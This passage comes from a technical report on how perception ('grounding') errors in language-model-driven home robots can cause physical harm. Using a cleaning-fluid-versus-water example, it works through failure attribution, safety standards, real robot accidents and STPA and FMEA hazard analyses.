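Studies also label errors differently. Yang and colleagues count an action with the wrong position or gripper angle as a planning error, and such actions account for the 44% of arm failures they attribute to planning. If the model chose the wrong position because it misjudged where the object was, the failure would be a grounding error as this report uses the term. Grounding errors could therefore make up anywhere from 33% to 77% of arm failures, though the share is probably well below 77% because the model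 was given the objects' positions.

The 9% that Siyao and colleagues report for reaching the target also depends on what counts as a grounding error. If stopping too far away because the target seems close counts, as an error about location, the share rises to 39%. If failing to detect arrival also counts, as an error about the model's own position, the share is 59%. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, adding memory errors to perception errors raises the share from 25–30% to 46–50%.

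*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* uses "grounding" more broadly when it examines VLMs that choose actions directly from images. Its grounding errors include any action whose preconditions don't hold, such as putting food into a fridge that is still closed. If the model knew the fridge was closed but forgot to open it, that would count as a planning error in this report.

### What a comparable study would hold fixed

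A study comparing perception with planning would need to use the same scenes, instructions, robot and skills in every condition. It would also need to give the planner the same kinds of information, so that it didn't get a complete object list in one condition and have to find the objects in another. Testing the system's own perception and ground-truth perception, each with the system's own plans and with ground-truth plans, would show how many tasks succeed only when both are corrected. None of the shares in the table comes from such a comparison.

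The researchers would define the labels before examining the failures, and at least two people would label a sample independently. They would report failures both as a share of all tasks and as a share of failed tasks, because the two shares can give very different impressions of the same results. In the ALFWorld results, for example, the system failed to acquire the state in 4.5% of tasks, but these cases made up 82% of its failures.

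The study also needs enough tasks. With 100 separate tasks in each condition, the hypothetical improvement from 40% to 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 24 points, so it could be due to chance. Using the same tasks in every condition usually gives a more precise comparison. Each added component doubles the number of combinations to test, so two components need four and CanTest's four capabilities would need sixteen.

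The skill vocabulary must also stay the same because, as Siyao and colleagues point out, what counts as a decision error depends on how much each skill does. Sitting beside the chair is a decision error if the model has separate "turn" and "sit" commands, but an execution error if it has a single "sit on the chair" command.

### Finding the fault within perception

Once an engineer has traced a failure to perception, the fault could still be in the depth camera, the detector, the map or another module. Fault identification looks for it by comparing outputs that should agree. Suppose the robot has three estimates of the water bottle's distance: one from the depth camera, one from a network that uses only the colour image, and one from the map. If at most one is wrong, the pattern of disagreement identifies it:

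| Camera and network | Camera and map | Network and map | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Depth camera |
| Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Network |
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Map, perhaps because someone moved the bottle |
| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | At least two estimates |
| Agree | Agree | Agree | None, or an error that all three share |

If there are only two estimates and they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Identifying up to $t$ faulty estimates by majority takes at least $2t + 1$ estimates, and they need to be independent. If the robot built its map from the same depth camera that supplies another estimate, both estimates can misplace the bottle against the wall, and the majority will wrongly identify the network as faulty.

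CanTest's perception oracle makes a simpler comparison. An image-recognition model provides the expected labels and boxes, and CanTest calculates an error for each object, which it then averages:

$$\epsilon = d - \text{IoU}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in meaning between the two labels, from 0 to 1, and IoU is the overlap between the two boxes. A perfect match scores −1. If the agent draws a perfect box around the cleaning fluid but calls it water, and $d$ is 0.6, the error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A correct label with a box overlap of 0.4 gives the same result, 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, so an engineer would need to keep $d$ and IoU separate to find the faulty module. CanTest may also mark a correct output as an error when the recognition model is wrong.

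### How far attribution is possible in a VLA

To use the replacement method, an engineer must be able to insert the correct output into the system. In a modular robot, the engineer can insert it into the world state or the symbolic plan, but a VLA usually has neither.

An engineer can still change what goes into the model and observe the result:

| Change | If success rises | If success doesn't rise |
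|---|---|---|
| Give the correct subtask as text | Wrong subtasks caused some failures | The subtasks may have been right, or the model may ignore the text |
| Highlight the correct object in the image | Choosing the wrong target probably caused some failures | The target may have been right, or the model may ignore the highlight |
| Start the gripper beside the correct object | The approach or the choice of target caused some failures | The grasp itself may be at fault |

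Replacing the subtask works best with models such as π0.5, which write a subtask before they move. Highlighting an object is a weaker substitute for true perception, because an unfamiliar mark can also disturb the movement. The engineer can record which object the gripper first closes on, which distinguishes many wrong-target errors from failed grasps of the right object.

Determining why the model chose the wrong target is harder. The earlier experiments that block routes inside the model can help, but they require access to the model's internal values and measure average effects over many trials, so they may not explain a single wrong grasp.

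## How a grounding error causes physical harm

A home robot that mistakes cleaning fluid for water can cause harm if the error changes a command, so that `pick(bottle_1)` refers to the wrong bottle. The robot must then carry out the command and hand the cleaning fluid to someone, who must drink it. A failed grasp, a barcode check or a glance at the label can prevent the harm.

### Five routes to harm

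Handing over the wrong substance can cause harm even when the robot makes every movement correctly. The injury happens after the robot has recorded the handover as a success, and the victim may be someone other than the recipient, such as a child who finds a glass of it. The wrong tool can injure the recipient during the handover. For example, if the software has labelled a knife "spatula", the robot may hold it with the blade towards the person.

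Putting an object in a dangerous place can cause harm much later. Suppose the robot's record lists the hob as off, which was true an hour ago, but someone has since turned it on. The robot puts a tea towel on the hob and leaves the kitchen before the towel catches fire. Putting cleaning fluid in the drinks cupboard also endangers people who don't know the robot moved it.

A collision causes immediate harm. The robot's arm may hit a glass cup that is missing from the depth image, or a person who has stepped into a space that was empty when the camera last imaged it.

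The software can also record a person as an object. If it labels someone asleep under a blanket as laundry, the plan may include picking them up. Even the label "obstacle" can be dangerous if the motion planner treats every obstacle as fixed. A robot arm can safely pass 5 cm from a cupboard, but a person that close may turn their head into its path.

Finally, the robot may fail to do something necessary. If the record wrongly lists the hob as off, the plan won't include `turn_off(hob)`. The robot makes no unusual movement, so its motion log contains no sign of the error.

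### Why most errors cause no harm

Research on automated driving offers a way to separate dangerous perception errors from harmless ones. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the vehicle's safety decision. When the vehicle follows another car, this happens if

$$d_{perceived} > d_{safe} > d_{real}$$

Suppose the safe distance is 60 m and the real distance is 50 m. If the software estimates 55 m, the vehicle still brakes and the error has no effect, but if it estimates 70 m, the vehicle doesn't brake. In the kitchen, a 1 cm error in the bottle's position is harmless if the gripper has 2 cm to spare, but a 4 cm error could make it knock the bottle over.

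A safety-relevant error also needs a dangerous situation to cause a crash. Missing the car ahead does no harm if that car is pulling away. A false alarm that makes the vehicle brake for one second at 130 km/h can cause a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 m away. Oboril and colleagues therefore calculate the collision rate as

$$\lambda = \sum_t \lambda_t \times p_t$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the rate of perception errors of type $t$ (underestimating or overestimating a danger) and $p_t$ is the probability of being in a situation where that error would cause a collision.

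An estimated 19.9% of severe misses could lead to a collision, based on 150 hours of drone recordings from German motorways. At that rate, a vehicle could make only one severe miss every 200,000 hours to average a million hours between severe collisions.

They also applied the model to a research detector that uses laser distance measurements. In 1.4 hours of recorded data, the detector made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting every frame separately gave an estimate of one severe collision about every 25 minutes, whereas counting each miss once would give one about every 2.3 hours. Both estimates are pessimistic because the researchers assumed that every car ahead was standing still.

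*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) counts a missed car as hazardous only if it is in a defined region of interest. Its results imply that a camera-based detector made some error in 40% to 47% of the test images but a hazardous error in about 0.5%. That 0.5% is roughly ten images, so the ratio of hazardous errors to all errors is uncertain.

Errors also have to last long enough to cause harm. In one example, the tracking software loses a stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, the 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. If the detector missed the car in 23% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. But glare that hides a car in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the real chance is higher.

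Salvi and colleagues make the cautious assumption that every hazardous miss causes a crash. They multiply the miss rate by the chance of encountering a stopped car in a given frame, assuming one every 500 m:

$$0.23 \times 0.0022 \times 1.0 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

This would mean a crash roughly every three minutes, so it is better read as a very loose upper limit than as a prediction.

Hazardous errors are harder to detect during driving than to define. In the same study, a neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images. The study's own monitor raised false alarms on 3% of the images but caught none of the hazardous misses.

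The driving percentages don't apply to home robots. A car's detector that misses the car ahead can still find it in the next frame, while a home robot may label a bottle once and use that label for the rest of the task.

### The risk of delivering cleaning fluid

The same multiplication works for the two bottles. These probabilities are invented, and each applies only if the events above it have happened:

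| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both bottles are on the counter | 0.05 |
| The robot confuses them | 0.02 |
| No check catches the error | 0.5 |
| The person drinks the cleaning fluid | 0.2 |

$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.0001$$

This is one harmful event in 10,000 deliveries. A household that asks for water ten times a day would reach 10,000 deliveries in less than three years, and 1,000 such households would have one harmful event a day on average.

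Engineers often have to measure these probabilities separately, for example by testing the detector in one study and people's behaviour in another. Multiplying the separate averages gives the right answer only if the events are independent. Dim light breaks this assumption because it makes the bottles harder to distinguish for the robot, for a camera-based check and for the person. Suppose one delivery in five happens in dim light:

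| | Dim light | Good light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot confuses the bottles | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| No check catches the error | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Person drinks the cleaning fluid | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All three happen | 0.0324 | 0.0004 | 0.0068 |

The averages in the first three rows are unchanged, but the combined risk is now 0.05 × 0.0068 = 0.00034, or about one in 2,900 deliveries. About 95% of the harm happens in dim light, so a better lamp might help more than a slightly better detector.

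An average over many homes can also understate the risk in the homes where it is highest. In homes where both bottles are always on the counter, the original figures give one harmful event in 500 deliveries.

The calculation also leaves out the case where the counter holds only cleaning fluid. If this happens in another 1% of deliveries and the robot accepts the bottle half the time, the added risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0005, five times the original. Testing only with both bottles present would therefore miss most of the risk.

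### What collision safeguards prevent

Industrial robots already have safeguards for people who work near them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), numbered ISO 10218-2, covers complete robot installations. It now contains most of the requirements for shared workspaces from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066. Its provisions include:

| Provision | How it works |
|---|---|
| Protective stop | The robot stops when a safeguard detects danger, such as a person entering a protected area |
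| Monitored standstill | The robot stays still with its motors powered, and the safety system responds if it moves |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot slows down or stops as a person gets closer |
| Power and force limiting | The robot limits the force of contact, with separate limits for a brief impact and for pinning part of the body |

These functions are safety-rated, which means engineers have to show that the functions are reliable enough for the risk. In speed and separation monitoring, the required distance depends on how far the person and the robot can move before the robot stops. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot takes half a second to stop. The person covers 0.8 m in that time. If the robot moves another 0.15 m and the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m, the robot must begin to stop by the time the person is 1.05 m away.

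ISO 10218 doesn't apply to the home robot, however. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and household products. The relevant standard is ISO 13482, and its current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval.

BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to the 2014 edition, explains that a moving robot must be able to stop safely when it senses an obstacle and must have speed limits that suit its task. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment also has clauses on stopping, speed control, object sensing and force control.

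These safeguards respond to distance, speed and force, so none of them detects that a bottle contains the wrong liquid. Those measurements hardly change if someone replaces a bottle of water with a similar bottle containing the same amount of cleaning fluid.

| Route | Stopping and separation | Force limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong substance or tool | Don't prevent it | Don't prevent poisoning, and may not prevent a cut |
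| Object in a dangerous place | Don't prevent it | Don't prevent it |
| Collision with something missing from the record | Can prevent it if the safety sensor detects the object | Reduce the injury |
| Person treated as an object | Can prevent it if the sensor doesn't depend on the label | Reduce the injury |
| Needed action not taken | Don't prevent it | Don't prevent it |

A grounding error can also make a force limit unsuitable. A force of 50 N spread over 1 cm² of a spatula may only press on the skin. The same force on 1 mm² of a knife's edge produces 100 times the pressure. ISO 10218-2 notes that risk depends on what the robot carries, contrasting a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues. If the robot's software chooses force limits by the object's label, it can choose the wrong ones when the object is mislabeled.

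Collision safeguards work best against recognition errors when they don't need to recognise anything. A laser scanner that stops the robot whenever something enters an area will stop it for a person, even if the camera software has labelled the person "laundry". Some factories automatically suspend such a scanner to let materials through, which is called muting. The system then has to distinguish materials from people, so a recognition error could be dangerous again.

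ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) addresses wrong decisions separately from collisions, with one clause on hazards from robot motion and another on incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. According to BSI's guide, manufacturers have to make incorrect decisions less likely and reduce the harm they could cause. For example, a robot that carries people should check that its passenger is seated before it moves. Checking a liquid before handing it over would be a similar precaution.

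### Injuries in the real world

In November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The first reports described what sounds like a grounding error. Dawn's *Industrial robot kills one in South Korea* (2023) cited a Yonhap news agency report that the machine had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. The AI Incident Database's entry on the death includes similar headlines.

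Police soon gave a different account. The Associated Press reported in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) that the robot only moved boxes onto pallets and didn't use advanced AI. It had no language planner. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check that this one was working properly. Security video showed him moving near it with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the robot. An official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

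The investigation was still under way, so this explanation was provisional. If it is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the machine didn't account for the man holding it. In that case, the error that killed him was closer to leaving him out of the machine's record of the scene than to mislabelling him.

The Associated Press also mentions a fatal accident at a milk factory in 2022 and a serious injury at a car parts factory in 2023. In both cases a robot crushed a worker, but the article doesn't link either accident to a recognition error.

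No public report appears to describe an injury caused by a language planner linking a word to the wrong object. The evidence for this danger comes from simulations, tests on text or images, and supervised experiments with robots. HEAL's plan to turn on a shower instead of a missing washing machine existed only as text. The driving studies use real recordings, but they calculate collision rates rather than count actual crashes.

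The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence of safety, because few robots do this kind of work in homes. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots for 2025, and says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

Even a long test without an injury might not show that the risk is low. If no harm occurs in $n$ independent deliveries, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk per delivery is about $3/n$. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 deliveries without harm, in homes where people store cleaning fluid as usual. An ethical test would have to use a harmless substitute for the cleaning fluid and count wrong deliveries instead of injuries.

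## Hazard analysis with STPA and FMEA

Engineers can't wait for injury statistics before they decide whether a home robot is safe, so they look for dangers in its design. In one common method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (Fakhravar, 2020) traces FMEA to a US military standard of 1949. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could lead to it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain STPA in a handbook for engineers.

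STPA covers accidents in which no component has failed. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was meant to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. The touchdown sensors responded, as designed, to the shaking when the legs unfolded, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The bottle robot could fail in the same way, because a detector that rarely labels cleaning fluid "water" still meets a specification that requires it to be right 98% of the time.

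### Losses and hazards

STPA has four steps, and the first is to decide what to prevent. A loss is any outcome unacceptable to the people affected. For the bottle robot, the losses could be injury or illness (L-1), damage to the home (L-2) and a person not getting what they asked for (L-3). A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint.

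| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The robot presents a harmful liquid as a drink | L-1 | The robot must present only drinkable liquids as drinks |
| H-2: The robot drops or spills something near a person | L-1, L-2 | The robot must hold an object until the person has it |
| H-3: The robot pushes or pulls a person too hard | L-1 | The robot must keep contact forces below a set limit |
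| H-4: The robot withholds something a person needs | L-1, L-3 | The robot must deliver the object or report that it can't |

The table omits "the detector mislabels a bottle" because that is one possible cause of H-1. An analyst who listed it as the hazard might overlook other causes, such as a refilled bottle. The table also omits drinking the liquid, because the robot can't control what the person does. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for a nuclear power plant, whose engineers can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind.

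### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. Each controller sends commands, receives feedback, and has a process model, which is its internal representation of the thing it controls.

| Controller | Commands | What it needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Requests, answers, "stop" | What the robot is holding | The robot's speech, the sight of the bottle |
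| Planner | `pick`, `go_to`, `hand_over` | Which objects exist, where they are and what they contain | World state, as text |
| Skill software | Arm and gripper movements | The object's position, the grip and the person's hand | Depth images, joint and force sensors |

The planner needs information about the bottle's contents, but no sensor in this design provides it. Leveson and Thomas recommend looking for such gaps by starting with each controller's responsibilities. A planner responsible for handing over only drinkable liquids has to be able to identify the liquid, so the design needs a barcode reader, a seal check or a way to ask the person. An engineer can find this gap before anyone builds the robot.

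### Unsafe ways to hand over a bottle

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it at all, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too soon or too late. The last type applies only to commands with a duration, such as `hand_over`, which lasts from the moment the robot holds out the object until the gripper has let go.

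| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner doesn't give `hand_over` when the robot is holding water that a person needs to take medicine | H-4 |
| Given | The planner gives `hand_over` when the bottle contains cleaning fluid | H-1 |
| Too early | The planner gives `hand_over` before the person is ready to take the bottle | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon | The planner ends `hand_over` before the person has a firm hold | H-2 |
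| Applied too long | The planner continues `hand_over` after the person has begun to pull the bottle away | H-3 |

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, the context must describe the real situation, whatever the controller believes about it. The context "when the bottle contains cleaning fluid", and the constraint that follows from it, cover both the case where the planner wrongly believes that the bottle contains water and the case where the world state correctly lists cleaning fluid but the language model selects it anyway as the closest match. Writing the context as "when the planner wrongly believes that the bottle contains water" would leave out the second case.

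An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard, such as the person reading the label, might prevent the harm. STPA is based on the worst case and doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but an analyst may not think of every context. A team that never considers a toddler reaching for the bottle could fill in every row of the table and still miss that danger.

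### Why the planner would give the command

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the explanations by where the control loop goes wrong. Applied to the cleaning fluid, his four classes look like this:

| Where the loop goes wrong | At the counter |
|---|---|
| The controller has correct information but makes an unsafe decision | The world state lists only cleaning fluid, and the planner substitutes it for the water |
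| The feedback is wrong or missing | The detector has labelled the cleaning fluid "water bottle" |
| The controller gives a safe command, but something else reaches the arm | The plan names the water, and a VLA reaches for its old place, where the cleaning fluid now stands |
| The harm happens without the command | The robot puts the cleaning fluid down beside the person, who takes it for the water |

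In STPA's terms, a grounding error is a flaw in the process model. The world state makes up most of the planner's process model, but the language model can add beliefs of its own, for instance that there must be water because the person mentioned it. Thomas also lists ways in which updating a process model can go wrong. His list fits all six of the grounding failures from the start of this report:

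| Failure | Process model | Scene | Fault in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referent | There is water on the counter | There is none | The planner starts from a default belief and never corrects it |
| Wrong referent | `bottle_1` is the water | It is the cleaning fluid | The detector supplies a wrong label |
| Wrong state | The cap is on | The cap is off | No update, because nothing checks the cap |
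| Wrong location | The bottle is against the wall | It is 25 cm nearer | The depth camera supplies the wall's distance |
| Outdated record | The water is on the left | Someone has swapped the bottles | The robot stopped looking too soon |
| Impossible action | The gripper can reach the water | The cleaning fluid is in the way | No update, because nothing checks reach |

The right repair depends on the cause of the error. Leveson and Thomas distinguish feedback that is wrong, feedback that the controller misreads or ignores, feedback that arrives late or never, and feedback that the design doesn't provide. A better camera could correct some wrong labels, but it wouldn't help a planner that receives a correct list of objects and adds a water bottle that isn't on it, or a robot that has no way to check a liquid.

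For a VLA, the analyst can still list the unsafe movements and the contexts that make them unsafe, but has to look for the causes by running experiments, such as swapping the bottles.

### Requirements that an engineer can test

"The planner must not hand over cleaning fluid" is too general to test directly. The scenarios help turn it into requirements with a clear pass or fail. The limits here are invented.

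| Requirement | Scenario it addresses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| `pick` must not start if the last confirmed sighting of the object is more than 7 seconds old | Someone moves or swaps the bottle | Give the skill records of known ages. It fails if it accepts a single one above the limit |
| `hand_over` must not start with a liquid unless a barcode and an unbroken seal, or the person's answer, identify it as drinkable | Wrong label, refilled bottle | Use a harmless liquid in place of cleaning fluid, with refilled bottles and counters without water. Allow no wrong handovers in 3,000 trials |
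| The gripper must not open until the person has carried 80% of the bottle's weight for 0.3 seconds | The command ends too soon | Have people take the bottle in different ways, including letting go early. It fails if it opens before the limit |

The age limit comes from the earlier model in which people move the bottle once every two hours on average, or every 7,200 seconds. If the engineer accepts a chance of one in 1,000 that someone has moved it since the last sighting, then

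$$1 - e^{-t/7200} \le 0.001$$

which gives a $t$ of at most 7.2 seconds. OmniNav, the home robot described earlier, would already exceed this limit, since it took 7.4 seconds after updating its map to confirm an object and choose where to stand. It would have to look again just before the grasp. During a meal, when people might move the bottle every ten minutes, the same calculation gives 0.6 seconds. At that point the robot has to watch the bottle while it reaches.

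Ordinary code can enforce the age limit and the release rule, so a failed test indicates a programming or sensor error. The contents check also depends on recognition and on people's answers, so it needs thousands of trials. Passing all 3,000 trials would show, with 95% confidence, that wrong handovers occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases like those tested.

### Amazon's warehouse robot

In March 2026, Amazon Robotics presented an STPA of a robot that carries goods through warehouses where people work. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, a laser scanner, a depth camera and a neural network that combines their data. The robot has no language planner. A path planner chooses its route, and a motion controller moves and stops it.

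The analysis starts from three losses and three hazards and finds nine unsafe control actions:

| Command | What makes it unsafe |
|---|---|
| Stop | Not given when a person is within braking distance |
| Stop | Given too late, because the software takes 150 ms when the fleet is overloaded |
| Stop | Held too long with nobody there, because the software has misclassified an object |
| Resume | Given too soon, with a person still 0.8 m away |
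| Slow down | Not given when a person is within 2 m |
| Slow down | Given wrongly, so that the robot slows to 1.5 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s |
| Reroute | Not given when the path leads into a restricted zone and the map is stale |
| Update the world state | Given too late, after the position estimate has drifted by more than 0.2 m |
| Update the world state | Given with high confidence but wrong classifications, because the input is unfamiliar |

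Several of the causes involve no broken part. In one scenario, staff wear yellow vests that differ from the training data. In another, someone has moved a stack of pallets that the robot uses to work out its position. In a third, 15 people and eight other robots are nearby. Every component stays within its own time limit, but together they take 116 ms to give the stop command, which should take no more than 100 ms.

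Negri derives eight requirements and proposes a "runtime safety supervisor" to meet them. It sits between the human operator and the navigation software. One part monitors the sensors for unfamiliar input, gradual changes in the data and delays. Another predicts risks a short time ahead, and a third changes the robot's mode, slows it down or stops it. If the supervisor detects unfamiliar input, for instance, it has to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. At full speed, the robot could cover almost 4 m in that time if it braked only at the end.

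The analysis includes "the map is stale" in an unsafe control action, but Leveson and Thomas would leave it out because it is a cause. None of the eight requirements sets a maximum age for the map, and only a general requirement to give the operator live performance data covers the missing reroute command.

The supervisor would help a home robot with only some grounding errors. It could slow the robot down when the camera image looks unlike the training data. But a clear bottle on a kitchen counter looks familiar whether it holds water or cleaning fluid, so the supervisor would not slow the robot down for mistaking one for the other.

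The framework was still in development when Negri presented it. Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with ten robots or the six-month field validation with 120. Amazon expects the supervisor design to meet all eight requirements, and one slide lists them as satisfied. Another slide refers to preliminary testing, but the presentation contains no test results.

### An FMEA worksheet for the scene record

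FMEA separates a failure from its cause and its effect. In Fakhravar's example, the failure mode is a damaged camera module. The cause is a missing protective part, and the effect is that the camera doesn't work. Engineers then rate each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection rating means that the failure will probably go unnoticed. Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number:

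$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

This short worksheet covers the interface between the bottle robot's perception and its planner. All the ratings are invented.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning fluid has the label "water" | The bottles look alike | The person may drink it | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| The entry is out of date | Someone moved the bottle | The arm misses or knocks something over | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |
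| The position is wrong | The depth camera measured the wall | The grasp fails or the bottle falls | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| The water has no entry | Glare hid the bottle | The robot reports that there is no water | 2 | 7 | 3 | 42 |
| A sleeping person has the label "laundry" | A blanket covers them | The robot tries to pick them up, with possibly fatal results | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The confused bottle ranks highest, as it should. But the person under the blanket ranks below the missed bottle, even though missing a bottle is only a nuisance. The engineer gave the person a low rating for occurrence because the mistake is rare, and a low rating for detection because a laser scanner will usually stop the arm. A team that works down the list until its budget runs out would improve the detection of water bottles before addressing the person under the blanket.

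### What the product hides

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, question whether it makes sense to multiply the ratings at all. The problem is visible in their scales, where occurrence runs from less than 0.01% (rated 1) to more than 5% (rated 10), and the chance that a failure goes unnoticed runs from less than one in 10,000 (rated 1) to more than one in five (rated 10). If one failure is rated 1 on both scales and an equally severe one is rated 10 on both, their risk priority numbers differ by a factor of 100, but undetected failures of the second kind are at least a million times as frequent (500 × 2,000).

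Ratings also depend on the scale and on who fills in the worksheet. In the previous section's invented estimate, the checks missed half of the confused bottles. On this scale, that miss rate calls for a detection rating of 10, which would raise the product from 315 to 450.

The car industry has an alternative called Action Priority, which the trade associations AIAG and VDA introduced in a joint handbook in 2019. It replaces the product of the three ratings with a table that gives each combination a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. This prevents many of the odd rankings that multiplication produces. But low ratings for occurrence and detection can still lower the priority of a severe failure, so the case of the person under the blanket may still not get attention. A safer rule would be to review every failure with a severity of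 9 or 10, whatever its other ratings.

### Whether FMEA can capture a wrong label

Negri considers two of his nine unsafe control actions "hardly capturable with traditional FMEA". They are the late update after the position estimate has drifted and the confident misclassification of unfamiliar input.

For misclassification, the claim is too strong. Mercolli and colleagues filled in an FMEA for a generic hospital workflow in which a machine-learning system finds tumours in scans. One failure mode is "faulty model prediction", and the table gives three causes:

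| Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model that isn't robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The last row covers wrong output from a system in which nothing has broken, and it has the highest number in the analysis. They chose cautious ratings because they assumed no knowledge of how robust the model was. They then drew a fault tree, which showed that a wrong prediction leads to the wrong treatment only if the doctors fail to notice it. They therefore proposed a lower detection rating once the hospital improves the doctors' review. The lower rating is justified only if the doctors catch the model's errors.

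An FMEA can list a wrong label as a failure mode, but the entry may be too general to be useful. "Faulty model prediction" doesn't indicate which images cause the error or which later actions make it dangerous. An engineer could add a row for cleaning fluid in a refilled water bottle, but no step in FMEA leads them to think of it. With STPA, the engineer at least starts from the handover and considers what could make it unsafe.

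The result also depends on which components the engineer includes. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, analysed a car camera's lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. They found 26 kinds of failure, from condensation and dead pixels to a broken lens, each of which alters the image or removes it. Misidentifying the bottle of cleaning fluid in a sharp, well-lit image is a detector failure, so an analysis of the camera alone would miss it.

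Negri's claim is more convincing for interactions. When 15 people and eight robots raise the total delay to 116 ms, every component is within its specification, so a worksheet organised by component has no failed component to list.

### Where occurrence ratings could come from

Ceccarelli and Secci left risk ratings out of their analysis because they lacked the data to make them credible. Instead, they altered driving photographs in 130 configurations to imitate the failures, and measured how much worse six object detectors performed. Such tests can show how severely a dirty lens affects a detector, but not how often lenses get dirty.

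Expert judgement is the usual substitute. Mercolli and colleagues recommend that people from several professions agree on the ratings, but warn that the results can still vary widely. They also advise against reusing the numbers from their example.

Testing the bottle robot's detector in realistic kitchens could supply part of the figure, but the engineer would also need to know how often cleaning fluid is on the counter. Recordings from robots in use would cover both, if someone checked what each bottle contained. If the true rate is about one confused bottle in 1,000 deliveries, measuring it to within 50% takes about 15,000 deliveries.

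The rating can also go out of date. In one of Negri's scenarios, the warehouse lighting becomes bluer over three months and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%. The new error rate of 8.3% would be in the top band of the hospital scale, but a worksheet from before the change would still show the lower rating.

### Using the methods together

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A part or process step and the ways it can fail | A loss and the commands that could lead to it |
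| Finds most easily | Parts that break, drift or give wrong output | Unsafe combinations of parts that all work |
| Result | Ratings, and what would detect each failure | Constraints, scenarios and requirements |
| Main weakness | Can miss interactions and human actions | Doesn't estimate how likely anything is |

Leveson and Thomas go further, reporting that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in less time. But they helped develop and teach the method, and their handbook gives no details of these comparisons beyond a reference to workshop presentations.

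For the bottle robot, the results of each method can inform the other. STPA shows that the robot needs to check a bottle's contents before handing over a liquid. An FMEA of the barcode reader can then list how that check might fail and how the robot would notice. The FMEA worksheet's entry for glare, in turn, gives the STPA analyst a concrete reason why feedback might be missing.

The closest published analyses only partly match this robot. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. MammoBot follows a procedure that the researchers defined with clinicians and patient representatives. They combined STPA with SHARD, a method for working out what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value.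 Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, with no component failure. SHARD's "wrong in value" would also fit the entry that lists cleaning fluid as water.

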